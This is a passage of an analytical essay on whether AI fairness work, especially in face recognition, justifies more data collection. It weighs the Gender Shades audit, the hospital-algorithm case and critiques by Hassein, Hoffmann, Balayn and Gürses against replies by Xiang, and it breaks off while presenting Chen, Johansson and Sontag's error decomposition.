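# Bias mitigation as gap-filling: do AI fairness measures justify more data collection?

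## What the dispute is about

Bias mitigation is any change to an AI system's data, model or outputs that aims to reduce unequal treatment or unequal error between groups of people. One common method is adding data. When developers notice that a system works worse for some group and that they have few examples of that group, they collect more. Critics object that this treats a social harm as a gap in a dataset, and so gives companies and states a respectable reason to keep collecting data. Researchers who defend the method answer that a system that fails some people harms them, and that nobody can find or fix the failure without data about them.

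Much of the argument refers back to one audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. The programs were Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Buolamwini and Gebru gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many women sit in their parliaments and because their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. A dermatologist gave each face its final rating on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, where the lower three points counted as lighter and the upper three as darker.

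Error rates in *Gender Shades*, in per cent:

| Program | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Although the figures for all faces look respectable, darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits and accounted for well over half of each program's mistakes. Image quality might have explained this, since some of the African portraits varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the count on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included many people from both skin groups. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors on these portraits involved darker-skinned women.

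Guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying the person, which is what the police mostly want. Error rates in identification also differ between groups. Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias* covered a US government test, published in 2019, of 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Some of the algorithms were up to 100 times better at identifying white faces.

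### Why thin training data became the explanation

Programs like these learn from examples. Developers collect photographs, label each with the right answer, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. These photographs are the training data. The developers hold back other labelled photographs, called the test set, to score the model at the end. A model trained on too few photographs of darker-skinned women can be bad at classifying them, and the developers won't notice if the test set also has too few. The test sets of the time were lopsided. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 per cent of IJB-A, a US government collection meant to be geographically diverse. Another standard set, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was by one estimate 77.5 per cent male and 83.5 per cent white.

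An error gap is the difference between a system's error rates for two groups of people. In IBM's case the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men came to 34.4 percentage points. The groups usually differ in some protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex or disability on which the law restricts discrimination. (Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type because racial categories shift from country to country and each covers many skin tones.)

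A group is under-represented when a dataset has too few examples of it for the dataset's purpose, which can happen even if the sample matches the population. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that a minority that makes up 5 per cent of the population will make up 5 per cent of a perfect sample, and the model may still learn that group badly. A developer with such a dataset can therefore still have a reason to collect more data.

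None of the three vendors disclosed its training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could only infer a shortage. They wrote that darker skin might be associated with facial geometries or ways of displaying gender that were less common in the training data. Lohr (2018) was less cautious in *Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy*, a New York Times report on the audit that stated this explanation as fact. The Bend Bulletin's reprint, *Facial recognition technology is accurate* (2018), includes the sentence "AI software is only as smart as the data used to train it." The Economist thought the bias probably came from the companies' training sets, according to the press round-up under MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. IBM and Microsoft took the same view and announced larger or better-balanced training sets.

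The guess was reasonable, since public face datasets leaned heavily on light-skinned celebrities and a model with little to learn from tends to do worse. But IBM's own researchers soon questioned it. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) called the data explanation a conjecture and noted that earlier work had not investigated causes. Using a close copy of the parliamentary portraits, they digitally lightened the skin of 212 dark-skinned women without changing other features, then ran IBM's classifier again. This corrected the labels of only 5 or 9 women, depending on the lightening method. In a separate test with other classifiers, cropping out the hair did not remove the gap either, and the evidence pointed instead to the lips, eyes and cheeks, including make-up. The IBM service they tested dated from August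 2018, months after the company had announced its rebalanced model, and it still classified only 82.5 per cent of dark-skinned women correctly, compared with 98.5 per cent of light-skinned women.

The experiment is consistent with the data explanation, since a model may have been trained on too few African women's faces, whatever their skin tone. But it undermines the idea that anyone knew which data were missing. A team that responded to the headline by collecting more faces with darker skin might have collected the wrong data.

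The explanation has persisted nonetheless. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, attributes the failures of 2018 to imbalanced training data and to how developers evaluated their systems.

### Three causes of harm

The term "biased data" covers problems that need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves after she collects many more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, and it gives women low scores. He also collects many more records of women, but this changes nothing, because his model learns from human assessors' ratings and more ratings from the same source carry the same prejudice.

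The smile detector has too few examples, and real datasets can have the same problem. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. A classifier trained on it did worse at recognising bridegrooms in photographs from Pakistan or India. Adding data is an obvious response to such shortages. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, assembled a face dataset "to fill missing demographic gaps", with roughly equal shares for 189 combinations of age, race and gender. A classifier trained on it labelled 72 per cent of Black women correctly, up from 65 per cent with the better of two older datasets, while the figure for white women fell from 79.2 to 78.5 per cent. The pictures came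 from existing public collections, so filling the gap did not require photographing anyone new, though those collections had already gathered people's faces, often by scraping the web.

The hiring model has a different problem, because its records encode past discrimination. The best-documented real case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program ranked patients by their predicted cost of care. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients have less access to care, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the score that brought automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

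The repair did not require data on more Black patients. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers kept the sample, predictors and training procedure the same and changed only the label, from future cost to an index that combined cost with health. On the manufacturer's data, which covered 3.7 million insured people, the number of excess active conditions among Black patients at a given score fell from 48,772 to 7,758, a cut of 84 per cent. The new label required information about illness, but the hospitals and insurers already held it. Enrolling more patients to correct for under-representation would only have added records with the same cost label.

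Accurate data can also pass on an injustice. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO" at a time when women ran 5 per cent of the largest American companies. A representative sample would return nearly all men, and somebody has to decide whether the search should do that. *ECHO* (2025) repeats in its catalogue of biases that flawless sampling leaves historical bias in place. Microsoft conceded this in June 2018, in the same announcement that promised more varied training data. Its researcher Hanna Wallach said that systems that learn to mimic the decisions of a biased society will reproduce that society's biases.

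Some facial recognition systems do harm when they work as intended. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed the use of facial recognition to identify people who defied the ban, with fines of 200,000 forint (about €500), as Euronews (2025) reported. According to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026), both organisers and participants could be fined, and Hungary became the first country in the European Union to outlaw LGBTI-themed assemblies. A more accurate system could protect bystanders from false matches, but it could only hurt marchers. Closing the error gap between dark and light faces would only distribute the fines more evenly among them.

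One technology can have several of these faults at once. Buolamwini and Gebru noted in 2018 that police in the United States were more likely to run face searches on African Americans, who were also underrepresented in the standard data sets that developers used to test the software. Of these two problems, only the underrepresentation is plainly a gap that more data can fill.

### The critics' claim, step by step

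Gap-filling means treating an algorithmic harm as a problem of missing data that can be fixed by adding more. Data capture means the large-scale collection and retention of data about people by companies or states. Critics argue that gap-filling contributes to data capture. Versions of this argument appear in *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020), the survey *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), and an essay in The Conversation. The argument is a chain of five claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

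1. People who find an algorithmic harm diagnose it as missing data. Sometimes they are right. The hospital program is a case where the diagnosis would have been wrong, and an experiment that varies the data or the label can tell the two situations apart.
2. The diagnosis leads to collection. Developers could instead give more weight to examples they already hold, change the label, or withdraw the system, so the thing to find out is what they actually do.
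3. Companies or states take the data, often from people with little say. Consent forms, payments and the origins of particular datasets bear on this.
4. The repair makes the system harder to oppose. Opponents who complained of unequal errors lose their complaint, while any objection to the purpose of the system remains unanswered. Evidence would have to come from what buyers, legislators and campaigners did after a repair.
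5. Control stays where it was. The people whose data closed the gap gain no power over what the system is for, or whether it runs at all.

Two familiar criticisms of gap-filling conflict. One is that added data do not close the error gap, so people have given up their data for little and the system remains as open to criticism as before. The other is that added data do close the gap, and that this entrenches the system. Both can hold in different cases, but hardly of the same system at the same time, unless its owner gets credit for closing the gap without having done so. Consent is a separate issue, since well-paid volunteers could supply the faces that make a police system work, and a dataset taken without permission could end up in a useful medical tool.

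The claim also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that some efforts to reduce bias have relied on exploitative data collection or have drawn people into systems that harm them. Critics call the second problem predatory inclusion, meaning that an excluded group is brought into a system on terms that harm or exploit it. Denton and colleagues mostly make the weak claim. They write that collection aimed at marginalised groups is "too often" exploitative, and that gathering more data from heavily surveilled populations "can" serve as predatory inclusion. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish the weak version.

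The strong version is that fairness work as such extends data capture, whatever the people doing it intend. The essay in The Conversation comes close to this, arguing that more data does not make people better represented and only increases how much poorly regulated companies watch them. Weinberg's survey contains both versions within a page. She writes that efforts to remove bias "can be" based on unethical collection, and then that including marginalised people in facial recognition datasets "ultimately justifies the widening of surveillance's net".

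Taken literally, the strong version is wrong about the hospital program, where changing the label removed most of the measured bias without changing the sample. Its defenders can reply that the repaired program would still run on the records of millions of patients, under the same manufacturer, and with a better reputation than before. But defenders who reply this way give up the claim about collection and rely instead on the claims about legitimacy and control, which need their own evidence.

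## The argument that inclusion legitimises data collection, and the replies

Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organiser in Brooklyn, objected to fairer face recognition before *Gender Shades* appeared. He had heard Joy Buolamwini describe having to put on a white mask before face-recognition software would register her. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), Hassein sympathised with her and supported her aims in the abstract, but asked who would benefit once machines could reliably identify Black people.

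Hassein pointed to the police. He cited Georgetown University researchers who found that half of American adults were in some law-enforcement face database, often because of a driving-licence photograph. Police in Baltimore had already used face recognition to identify people who took part in the uprising over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in custody in 2015. Hassein expected that most of those using the technology on any large scale would be oppressors of Black Americans, so he saw no reason for Black Americans to make their faces easier to process. Poor recognition might even give them some temporary, partial cover. He suggested demanding a ban on police use of such unreliable tools and developing hardware to defeat them, such as glasses that hide the face from cameras. He did not reject technology as such, and ended by calling on communities to build their own.

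Hassein gives colour film as an early example of biased technology. The film originally suited light skin, and dark-skinned people came out badly in photographs until furniture makers and chocolate sellers, who needed darker tones to show up in pictures of their products, paid for improvements. But those improvements also gave dark-skinned families better photographs, so a repair made for profit can still leave people better off.

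A year later Powles and Nissenbaum, in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), extended the objection from policing to AI in general. They regard bias as a social problem that no computational fix can fully solve. They also think a successful fix can do damage. In their example, designers who equalise the representation of women of colour in a face dataset help to perfect tools of surveillance and classification, and expose minorities to further harm. Worst of all, in their view, looking for fixes keeps people from asking whether anyone should build the system.

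Their most original idea is that admitting to bias can be a "strategic concession". A company that presents AI as inevitable loses little by conceding that its products are biased. Bias then becomes another problem, like job losses and safety hazards, that society tolerates in return for innovation. Since nobody can remove bias entirely, the company always has another improvement to announce, even if it only changes which people the system harms.

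### How a repair can protect the system

*Terms of inclusion* (Hoffmann, 2020) gives the fullest account of the mechanism. In it, the information scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann studies the promises of inclusion that technology companies and research centres made after years of scandal. She treats these promises as a form of discursive violence, meaning talk that makes harmful conditions look normal and so weakens resistance to them. She models her analysis on the work of the political scientist Cynthia Enloe, who described how whole societies come to depend on military values and see them as ordinary.

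On Hoffmann's account, a company that announces a more inclusive face dataset concedes that its earlier product harmed people, but treats the harm as a fault of the old version and the new version as progress. Critics who had asked the company not to collect certain data or build certain products then find that the discussion has moved to how to do these things better. Hoffmann writes of a "near total absence of the word 'no'" in discussions of data ethics.

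The repair also requires engineers and access to the model, so the firm at fault is the obvious party to do it, and protesters and legislators have little to contribute. The firm gets good press when it releases the new version, and it may also have more detailed data about its users, which it can sell or use for marketing. Its show of good intentions can also help keep regulators and watchdogs away.

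Hoffmann's best illustration is the dating app Tinder. After reports that other users were harassing transgender people and targeting them for exclusion, Tinder offered more gender options and filters and ran an advertising campaign about its diverse community. Hoffmann grants that finer controls can reduce harm to an individual. But transgender users still had to manage their own safety, and the company became no more accountable to them.

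Her method limits what she can prove. She calls her selection of material "not exhaustive, but selective", and her reading open-ended and provocative rather than definitive. The mission statements, advertisements, conference descriptions and product changes she examines are good evidence that companies talk in this way and that the talk fits together as she describes, but they cannot show how often a repair leads to more data collection. She also doesn't name a regulator that backed off after a company promised to be more inclusive, so the political reward remains a plausible guess.

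One of Hoffmann's endnotes also records a case that fits her argument poorly. She had used IBM's balanced face dataset as an example of the inclusive response. While she was revising the article, IBM announced that it would stop working on face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would no longer sell it to the police. Hoffmann wrote that the long-term meaning of these decisions was unclear, but all three firms had turned down at least part of a market. According to the legal scholar Alice Xiang, IBM withdrew partly because of a controversy over another dataset it had assembled to reduce bias. Trying to be more inclusive had brought IBM more scrutiny, whereas the mechanism Hoffmann describes would lead us to expect less.

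### From company promises to European law

In 2021 Balayn and Gürses, two computer scientists at Delft University of Technology, applied the argument to legislation in *Beyond Debiasing*. They wrote it for European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil-liberties groups. They use "debiasing" to mean technical bias mitigation, and they found that European Union documents on AI favoured debiasing datasets as the remedy for discrimination.

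Balayn and Gürses are partly worried about the power of providers. If the law relies on debiasing, the provider of a system decides what counts as discrimination and how much correction is worth paying for. It can also choose a test set and a fairness measure that its own product passes. They find it paradoxical to make providers the judges of the inequality their products cause.

A rule that rewards debiasing gives providers a reason to collect more data on groups for which data are scarce, and these groups are often the most vulnerable to surveillance. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for what became the AI Act would have let providers process sensitive data, which reveal protected or intimate traits, to detect and correct bias. Balayn and Gürses complained that the Commission had not considered the risk to the groups it meant to protect.

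They are not consistent about how strong this effect is. In one place they write that debiasing policy "may incentivise" more collection, and in another that debiasing methods are "likely to intensify" surveillance of these groups. When they describe the incentive, they cite only one news report, about a contractor who gathered faces for Google. They also expect high production costs to make companies either ignore discrimination or do the minimum that the law requires, but a company that does the minimum may not collect much data. This fits with their expectation of more collection only if the cheapest way to comply is to take data on bad terms. They do fear this, since they describe companies that save money by scraping pictures from the web and skirting privacy.

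Their recommendations are less sweeping than the criticism. They want hard limits on access to sensitive data for debiasing and auditing, and they ask policymakers not to increase surveillance of minorities for either purpose. But they would keep bias audits as a first filter for finding systems that need closer examination. They also note that European activists have long demanded statistics on ethnicity in policing, because without them nobody can prove discrimination. They see gathering such statistics as different from building race into the systems that administer people's lives.

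Above all, they want every assessment of bias to include an assessment of what the system is for. Their example is a program that distributes punishing warehouse jobs or high-interest loans. Such a program could treat all groups equally and still harm everyone it selected. In EDRi's *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, a summary of the report, the association adds that some systems should not be used however well they perform. (EDRi commissioned and reviewed the report but did not adopt it as its own position.)

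### Predatory inclusion

The term predatory inclusion comes from the historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor, who wrote about American housing. For decades, lenders and officials had refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. When it ended, Black buyers could enter the market, but on terms that harmed them. As Balayn and Gürses summarise her work, the end of redlining led to further discrimination and entrenched racial inequality in the housing market.

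Balayn and Gürses use the term for exploitative finance, such as services that bring people without bank accounts into a system designed to profit from them. They warn that even "participatory" debiasing, in which companies invite affected communities to help, can become predatory. The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, applies the term to face data. It asks whether researchers should collect more data about heavily surveilled people to build tools that can surveil them further.

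The analogy with housing is imperfect. A Black family with a ruinous mortgage was both included and exploited, but in face recognition the people included and the people harmed can be different. A man who lets a contractor scan his face contributes to a product that police may later use on a stranger. If the contractor underpays or misleads him, better pay and honest forms would put that right. But no payment to him can make up for the harm the stranger suffers from the product's use, because he cannot consent on the stranger's behalf. Critics who cite exploitative data collection as proof that a system is illegitimate confuse these two complaints.

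### Which premises are factual and which are moral

The critics' texts mix empirical and moral claims. The table separates the main ones and gives the kind of consideration that would weaken each.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Kind | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and similar bodies will control most face recognition that matters | Hassein | Empirical | Important uses elsewhere, such as access to benefits or safety on the road |
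| Poor recognition gives a group some cover | Hassein | Empirical | Wrongful arrests after false matches |
| Talk of repair displaces talk of not building | Powles and Nissenbaum; Hoffmann | Empirical | Bans and withdrawals that follow a finding of bias |
| Firms gain data, good press and lighter scrutiny from a repair | Hoffmann | Empirical | Repairs that bring lawsuits or stricter rules |
| Debiasing policy increases collection from minorities | Balayn and Gürses | Empirical | Providers that comply with data they already hold |
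| It is wrong to make an unjust system work better | Hassein; Powles and Nissenbaum | Moral | A duty to the people whom the system already harms by its mistakes |
| Nobody should have to accept a system's terms in order to get equal treatment | Hoffmann | Moral | Cases where equal treatment is impossible without some data |

The critics' argument depends on its moral premises more than they usually acknowledge. Even if all the empirical premises were true, a citizen who thinks the police should have accurate face recognition would welcome the better training data, the good press and the end of the controversy. A citizen who thinks the police should never have it can reject the repair even if it involves no new data. Hassein is open about his moral premises, describing himself as a police and prison abolitionist and building his case from there. Readers who don't share his view of the police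 can accept every fact in his essay and still reach the opposite conclusion.

The empirical premises matter most to people in between, who would tolerate a system if it were fair and want to know what must be given up to make it fair. The replies are mainly for them.

### Errors hurt people too

The most developed reply comes from Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, a maker of cameras and image sensors with an interest in the outcome. *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* (Xiang, 2022) covers all computer vision that learns from pictures of people, including face recognition, camera autofocus and pedestrian detection in self-driving cars. Xiang calls people "seen" if developers used images of them, or of people like them, to build or test a system, and "mis-seen" if the finished system works badly on them, for instance by missing their face or mistaking them for someone else. People would like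 to be neither, but Xiang argues that avoiding being seen can lead to being mis-seen.

She sorts the harms of being mis-seen into four kinds:

- Worse service. Florida used face recognition to verify people who applied for unemployment benefits. Applicants whom the software could not verify had to wait between two and six hours for a video call.
- Weaker security. A phone that confuses similar faces may open for a relative, and the same fault in a door lock or a payment system lets in burglars and thieves.
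- Loss of a good or an opportunity. Nijeer Parks, a Black man, spent ten days in jail in 2019 after a false match and paid close to $5,000 to defend himself before the case collapsed.
- Insulting or stereotyped treatment, as when Google Photos labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas.

Small failures can also add up. Xiang imagines a day when a phone, a fare gate, a café till and an office door all fail to recognise the same person, and in the evening the office lights go out because the sensors detect nobody in the room. She concedes that few commercial products would fail one person so consistently. Medical failures are more serious, since a patient gains nothing from a wrong reading. A commentary from the University at Buffalo (2024) mentions a December 2022 lawsuit alleging that the Apple Watch's blood-oxygen sensor was biased against people with darker skin.

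American law, as Xiang describes it, protects people unevenly against these two risks. Under some state laws, a company is liable simply for taking someone's face data without consent. A company whose product misreads a face is liable only if the mistake leads to some other legal injury. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a faulty face-recognition match, had to sue under the constitutional ban on unlawful seizures and a state civil-rights act. Xiang concludes that developers have much more to fear from privacy law than from a biased product. If she is right, Hoffmann's account of the rewards leaves out a large legal risk, because a firm that gathers face data in the name of fairness may be sued for it even if it also gets good press.

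The critics can accept nearly all of this. Hassein himself mentioned unreliability as a reason to forbid police use. An error gap is a reason to act, but collecting data is only one of the actions a company or government could take. A ban would have kept Parks out of jail as surely as a better algorithm. It would also have protected people whom better algorithms endanger, such as a protester whom the software matches correctly. Xiang agrees about law enforcement, writing that a prohibition can simply resolve the tension there.

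Her reply is therefore strongest where withdrawing the system would also harm the people it misreads. People with dark skin do not benefit if self-driving cars stay on the road with poor pedestrian detection, but taking the cars off the road would also do harm if they turn out to be safer than human drivers. The Florida case falls in between. The state could have bought software trained on more varied faces. It could also have hired enough staff to answer the video calls promptly, which would have helped every rejected applicant without collecting more photographs. Powles and Nissenbaum's complaint about diversion applies well here, because people debating training data can easily overlook the staffing.

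### Absence from the data is poor protection

One problem with Hassein's hope of partial cover is that the police search a reference set of known faces, such as mugshots or licence photographs, rather than the training pictures. Given a picture of an unknown person, the software turns it and each face in the reference set into a string of numbers, then returns the reference faces whose numbers are closest to the picture's.

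Being in the reference set exposes a person to a search. Xiang points out that a set of unnamed faces is nearly useless for this purpose, because a match would not give the police a name. A woman whose face no developer has used for training may still be in the reference set because she holds a driving licence. The Georgetown figure that Hassein quoted, half of all American adults, refers to law-enforcement databases of this sort. If all Black Americans stayed out of the training data, they would still be in those databases, and the software would compare their faces less accurately.

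The effect of poor accuracy depends on whether the system misses the right person or names the wrong one. A miss protects someone who does not want to be found, but a false match implicates someone else, probably a person who resembles the suspect, so errors that hide one Black man may implicate another. Operators can trade one error for the other by changing how close a match must be before the software reports it, and Black residents have no say in that setting. According to Xiang's summary of the American record, low representation produced poor accuracy, and the police used the systems on minorities anyway.

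She admits that the distinction between training and use is imperfect. Anyone with a reverse image search can now put names to many anonymous pictures. Some systems also keep learning from the pictures they process, so people are watched and used for training at the same time. When that happens, she thinks privacy should still take priority. She also expressly declines to encourage wider deployment to gather more varied data.

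The critics have a good answer to the reply as a whole. Inaccuracy did sometimes stop deployment, through politics, and some of the evidence is in Xiang's own article. She writes that the policy response to biased face recognition centred on moratoriums. California suspended its use in police body cameras, and Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California barred city agencies from using it. If campaigners won these restrictions partly by pointing to unequal errors, a developer who closes the error gap takes away one of their better arguments. Xiang replies that such measures cover only particular government uses in particular places, not private surveillance or most other computer vision.

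This leaves a hard moral choice that neither side addresses directly. While the errors persist, they help the campaign for a ban, but they also send innocent people to jail. A campaigner who discourages repairs in the hope of a ban is risking other people's liberty. That risk may be reasonable if a ban is close, but it seems much harder to justify in a city where no ban is in prospect. An engineer who repairs the system takes a different risk, that the police will use the improvement to watch more people.

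### Fairness work that collects nothing

Another reply is that reducing bias often does not require gathering more data, as the hospital program showed. Xiang makes the same point about criminal justice. Black Americans have been arrested for drug crimes at higher rates than white Americans despite offending at similar rates. A program that learns from arrest records will therefore overestimate the risk posed by Black defendants, and adding more arrest records of Black people will not fix this. She recommends measuring and counteracting the distortion, or predicting something less distorted than arrest.

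In her view, this is generally true of systems that learn from tables of records, but images are the exception. A simple model can learn from a few thousand rows of a table, while some recognition tasks can take millions of pictures, and researchers commonly trace bias in computer vision to datasets that are too small or too uniform. Even with images, developers have alternatives to collecting more data, such as making a photo-captioning model focus on the relevant part of the picture rather than on cues that correlate with gender. Balayn and Gürses also recognise such alternatives, and criticise European policymakers for thinking only of datasets and forgetting that engineers can correct models and outputs too.

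The claim about data capture therefore fits face recognition and similar technologies much better than it fits programs that score patients, defendants or borrowers. But critics can reply that even a repair that adds no training data may require knowing which people belong to which group, to measure the gap. They can also reply that most of Hoffmann's mechanism does not depend on collection. A firm that changes a label or a formula can still concede the harm, announce a better version, keep control of the repair and enjoy the good press. It misses only the finer data among the rewards she lists. The reply about data capture therefore does little to weaken her argument about legitimacy, whereas Balayn and Gürses's warning about surveillance holds only for repairs that require new data.

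### Would firms have gathered the data anyway?

The last reply is that companies might collect the same data even without fairness as a reason. They collected data about people long before anyone worried about fairness, and they have plenty of commercial reasons to continue. Hoffmann herself says that detailed data on users are valuable for marketing and resale. A company with that motive does not need an error gap to start collecting. If it would have taken the same pictures from the same people anyway, then fairness served as publicity and did not increase collection.

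The two motives are difficult to separate from outside. Xiang cites a report on how Apple tried to prevent Face ID, the system that unlocks its phones, from being racist. According to the report, Apple used more than a billion images to train the system. But a company that wants to sell a phone around the world needs the phone to recognise its customers, and outsiders cannot tell from the total how many fewer images Apple would have used if it had cared only about the average user.

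Critics can accept that firms have a commercial motive to collect data and still argue that fairness can give them permission they would otherwise lack. European law restricts the processing of data on ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, and the Commission's proposal allowed some of this processing specifically so that providers could detect and correct bias. The reply fails for data of this kind, because providers could not use that exception without the fairness rationale. Fairness can also change whom a company approaches, because closing an error gap requires seeking out the group on which its system does badly, whereas a firm that only wants many faces may take whichever are cheapest.

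A sensible test is therefore to identify which data a firm obtained that the law, public opinion or its own indifference would otherwise have kept it from collecting. This may be very little for a web company that already stores its users' photographs, but it may be the whole collection for a contractor who sets out to scan dark-skinned strangers in the street. The answer will vary from firm to firm, which is another reason to distrust the strong version of the claim.

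### A skin-cancer classifier and a police search

Whether inclusion justifies collecting more data depends heavily on what a system is for, as two invented cases show. In both, the system works worse for people with dark skin, and the developer proposes to collect more pictures of them.

The first is a program that estimates from a photograph whether a mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Suppose the program misses 100 of every 1,000 melanomas on light skin and 300 of every 1,000 on dark skin, and that a larger set of pictures would reduce the misses on dark skin to 100 per 1,000. The program would then catch 200 more cases in every 1,000 dark-skinned patients with the disease.

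Hassein's reasons for refusing apply to almost none of this when the program detects skin cancer. A missed cancer does not protect the patient, and the person in the photograph wants the program to work. The photographs are typically close-ups of skin, which would be of little use to anyone trying to find the patient. Xiang notes that biometric privacy laws would not apply to them. A hospital could still temporarily withhold the program from dark-skinned patients until it works for them, but doing so permanently would deny them a benefit that light-skinned patients receive.

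The weak version of the critics' claim still applies. A developer might offer free skin checks in a poor district in exchange for pictures, then sell the program only to private clinics that the patients can't afford. That would be predatory inclusion, and fairer terms would fix it. Powles and Nissenbaum might also ask whether dark-skinned patients get late diagnoses because of the program or because they rarely see a dermatologist. If the cause is mostly a shortage of doctors, the developer has worked on the less important problem.

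In the second case, a city's police compare pictures from street cameras with a reference set of one million licence photographs. Suppose each comparison has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a false match when the suspect is a white man and a 1 in 10,000 chance when the suspect is a Black woman. (Real error rates also depend on who is in the licence photograph.) A search for the white man then returns about 10 wrong people, and a search for the Black woman returns about 100. After the developer collects more pictures of Black women, a search for the Black woman also returns about 10 wrong people.

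For anyone who might have been among the other 90, this is an improvement. But the police may respond to a better tool by using it more. If they run ten times as many searches for Black women, as many people are wrongly matched as before, even though the error gap for a single search has disappeared. The police also become better at finding the people they look for. Whether that is good depends on whom they look for, and in Hungary they may now look for people who attend a banned Pride march.

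The critics' reasons apply almost fully here, and even Xiang thinks a ban is a simple way out. People who support the police search will disagree, but their disagreement is about policing, so more information about training data would not settle it.

The same technology could serve different purposes. A life insurer could buy the skin program and use it, without telling anyone, to reject applicants with suspicious moles. The city could restrict the face search to missing children and require a judge's order for each search. The error gaps and the proposed collections would be unchanged, but many readers would be less willing to contribute pictures of skin and more willing to contribute pictures of faces.

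Purpose alone cannot decide the matter, however, because data and models can be reused for other purposes. Developers usually build a vision system by taking a general model trained on a very large collection of pictures and adapting it to a particular task with a smaller one. Xiang describes Amazon's Rekognition, a general service for detecting and analysing faces that customers can adapt to a wide range of uses. Amazon's guidance suggests using it to choose a flattering profile picture. A customer could in principle apply its emotion predictions to classroom monitoring or hiring, although Amazon warns that they may not reflect what a person feels. Someone who gives a photograph so that cameras will focus properly on dark faces may therefore improve a tool that they would never have agreed to support. This risk is considerable for photographs of faces, though small for a close-up of a mole.

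Xiang sees two ways to protect such a contributor. The law can require individual consent, as some privacy laws already do, but people often can't understand the forms or negotiate over them, and a general model has no fixed purpose for them to consent to. Alternatively, legislators can decide which uses of the technology are acceptable and forbid the rest, so that contributors know which uses are ruled out. A legislature would then decide Powles and Nissenbaum's question of whether to build the system at all. This protects contributors only from the uses that the legislature forbids, and Hungary's parliament permitted the search.

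## How an error gap becomes a case for collecting data

When a developer finds an error gap in a system that most people want to keep, someone still has to work out whether more data would help. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) set out a procedure for this. At the time, most researchers in their field took the data as fixed and constrained the model, which often made it less accurate. They thought this was hard to defend in medicine, where extra errors can be devastating, and argued that developers should examine the data first.

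### Noise, variance and bias

The procedure begins with the absolute size of the gap for one kind of error, such as rejecting a good applicant. Any one training set may be lucky or unlucky, so Chen and colleagues use expected error, the average over all the training sets of that size that the developer might have drawn. They prove that each group's expected error is the sum of three parts, called noise (N), bias (B) and variance (V), so that for groups 1 and 2

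gap = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|

Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the recorded facts. If two loan applicants fill in identical forms and only one repays, every model is wrong about one of them. Variance is the error that depends on which people happen to be in the sample. A model trained on few members of a group would predict differently for that group if the sample contained other people. Bias, which has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the debate, is the distance between the model's typical prediction and the best possible one. It usually arises because the model is too simple to fit the group.

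| Part of the error | Usual cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Too few examples of the group | Records of more people |
| Noise | Recorded facts that do not settle the outcome | More facts about each person |
| Bias | A model that cannot fit the group | A better model |

An error gap can therefore create demand for data on more people and for more data about each person. After *Gender Shades*, IBM and Microsoft sought data on more people.

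The demand for more facts about each person is harder to satisfy. Chen and colleagues treat noise as the effect of unmeasured facts, and on that view almost any remaining error is a reason to measure something else. They also prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can close the error gap in expectation unless the developer gathers more information or accepts more bias or variance than the best possible model would have. In practice, the developer must either learn more about people or make some predictions worse, which makes collecting data sound like the humane choice.

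The differences in the formula can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out. One group might have 3 points less noise than another but 3 points more variance, which leaves no gap. Collecting data on more people would then remove the variance and open a 3-point gap, although nobody would be worse off.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried the procedure on three datasets. One contained American census records for 32,561 people, which a model used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8 per cent of the women who did and 38.8 per cent of the men (false negatives). It wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3 per cent of lower-earning women and 11.1 per cent of lower-earning men (false positives).

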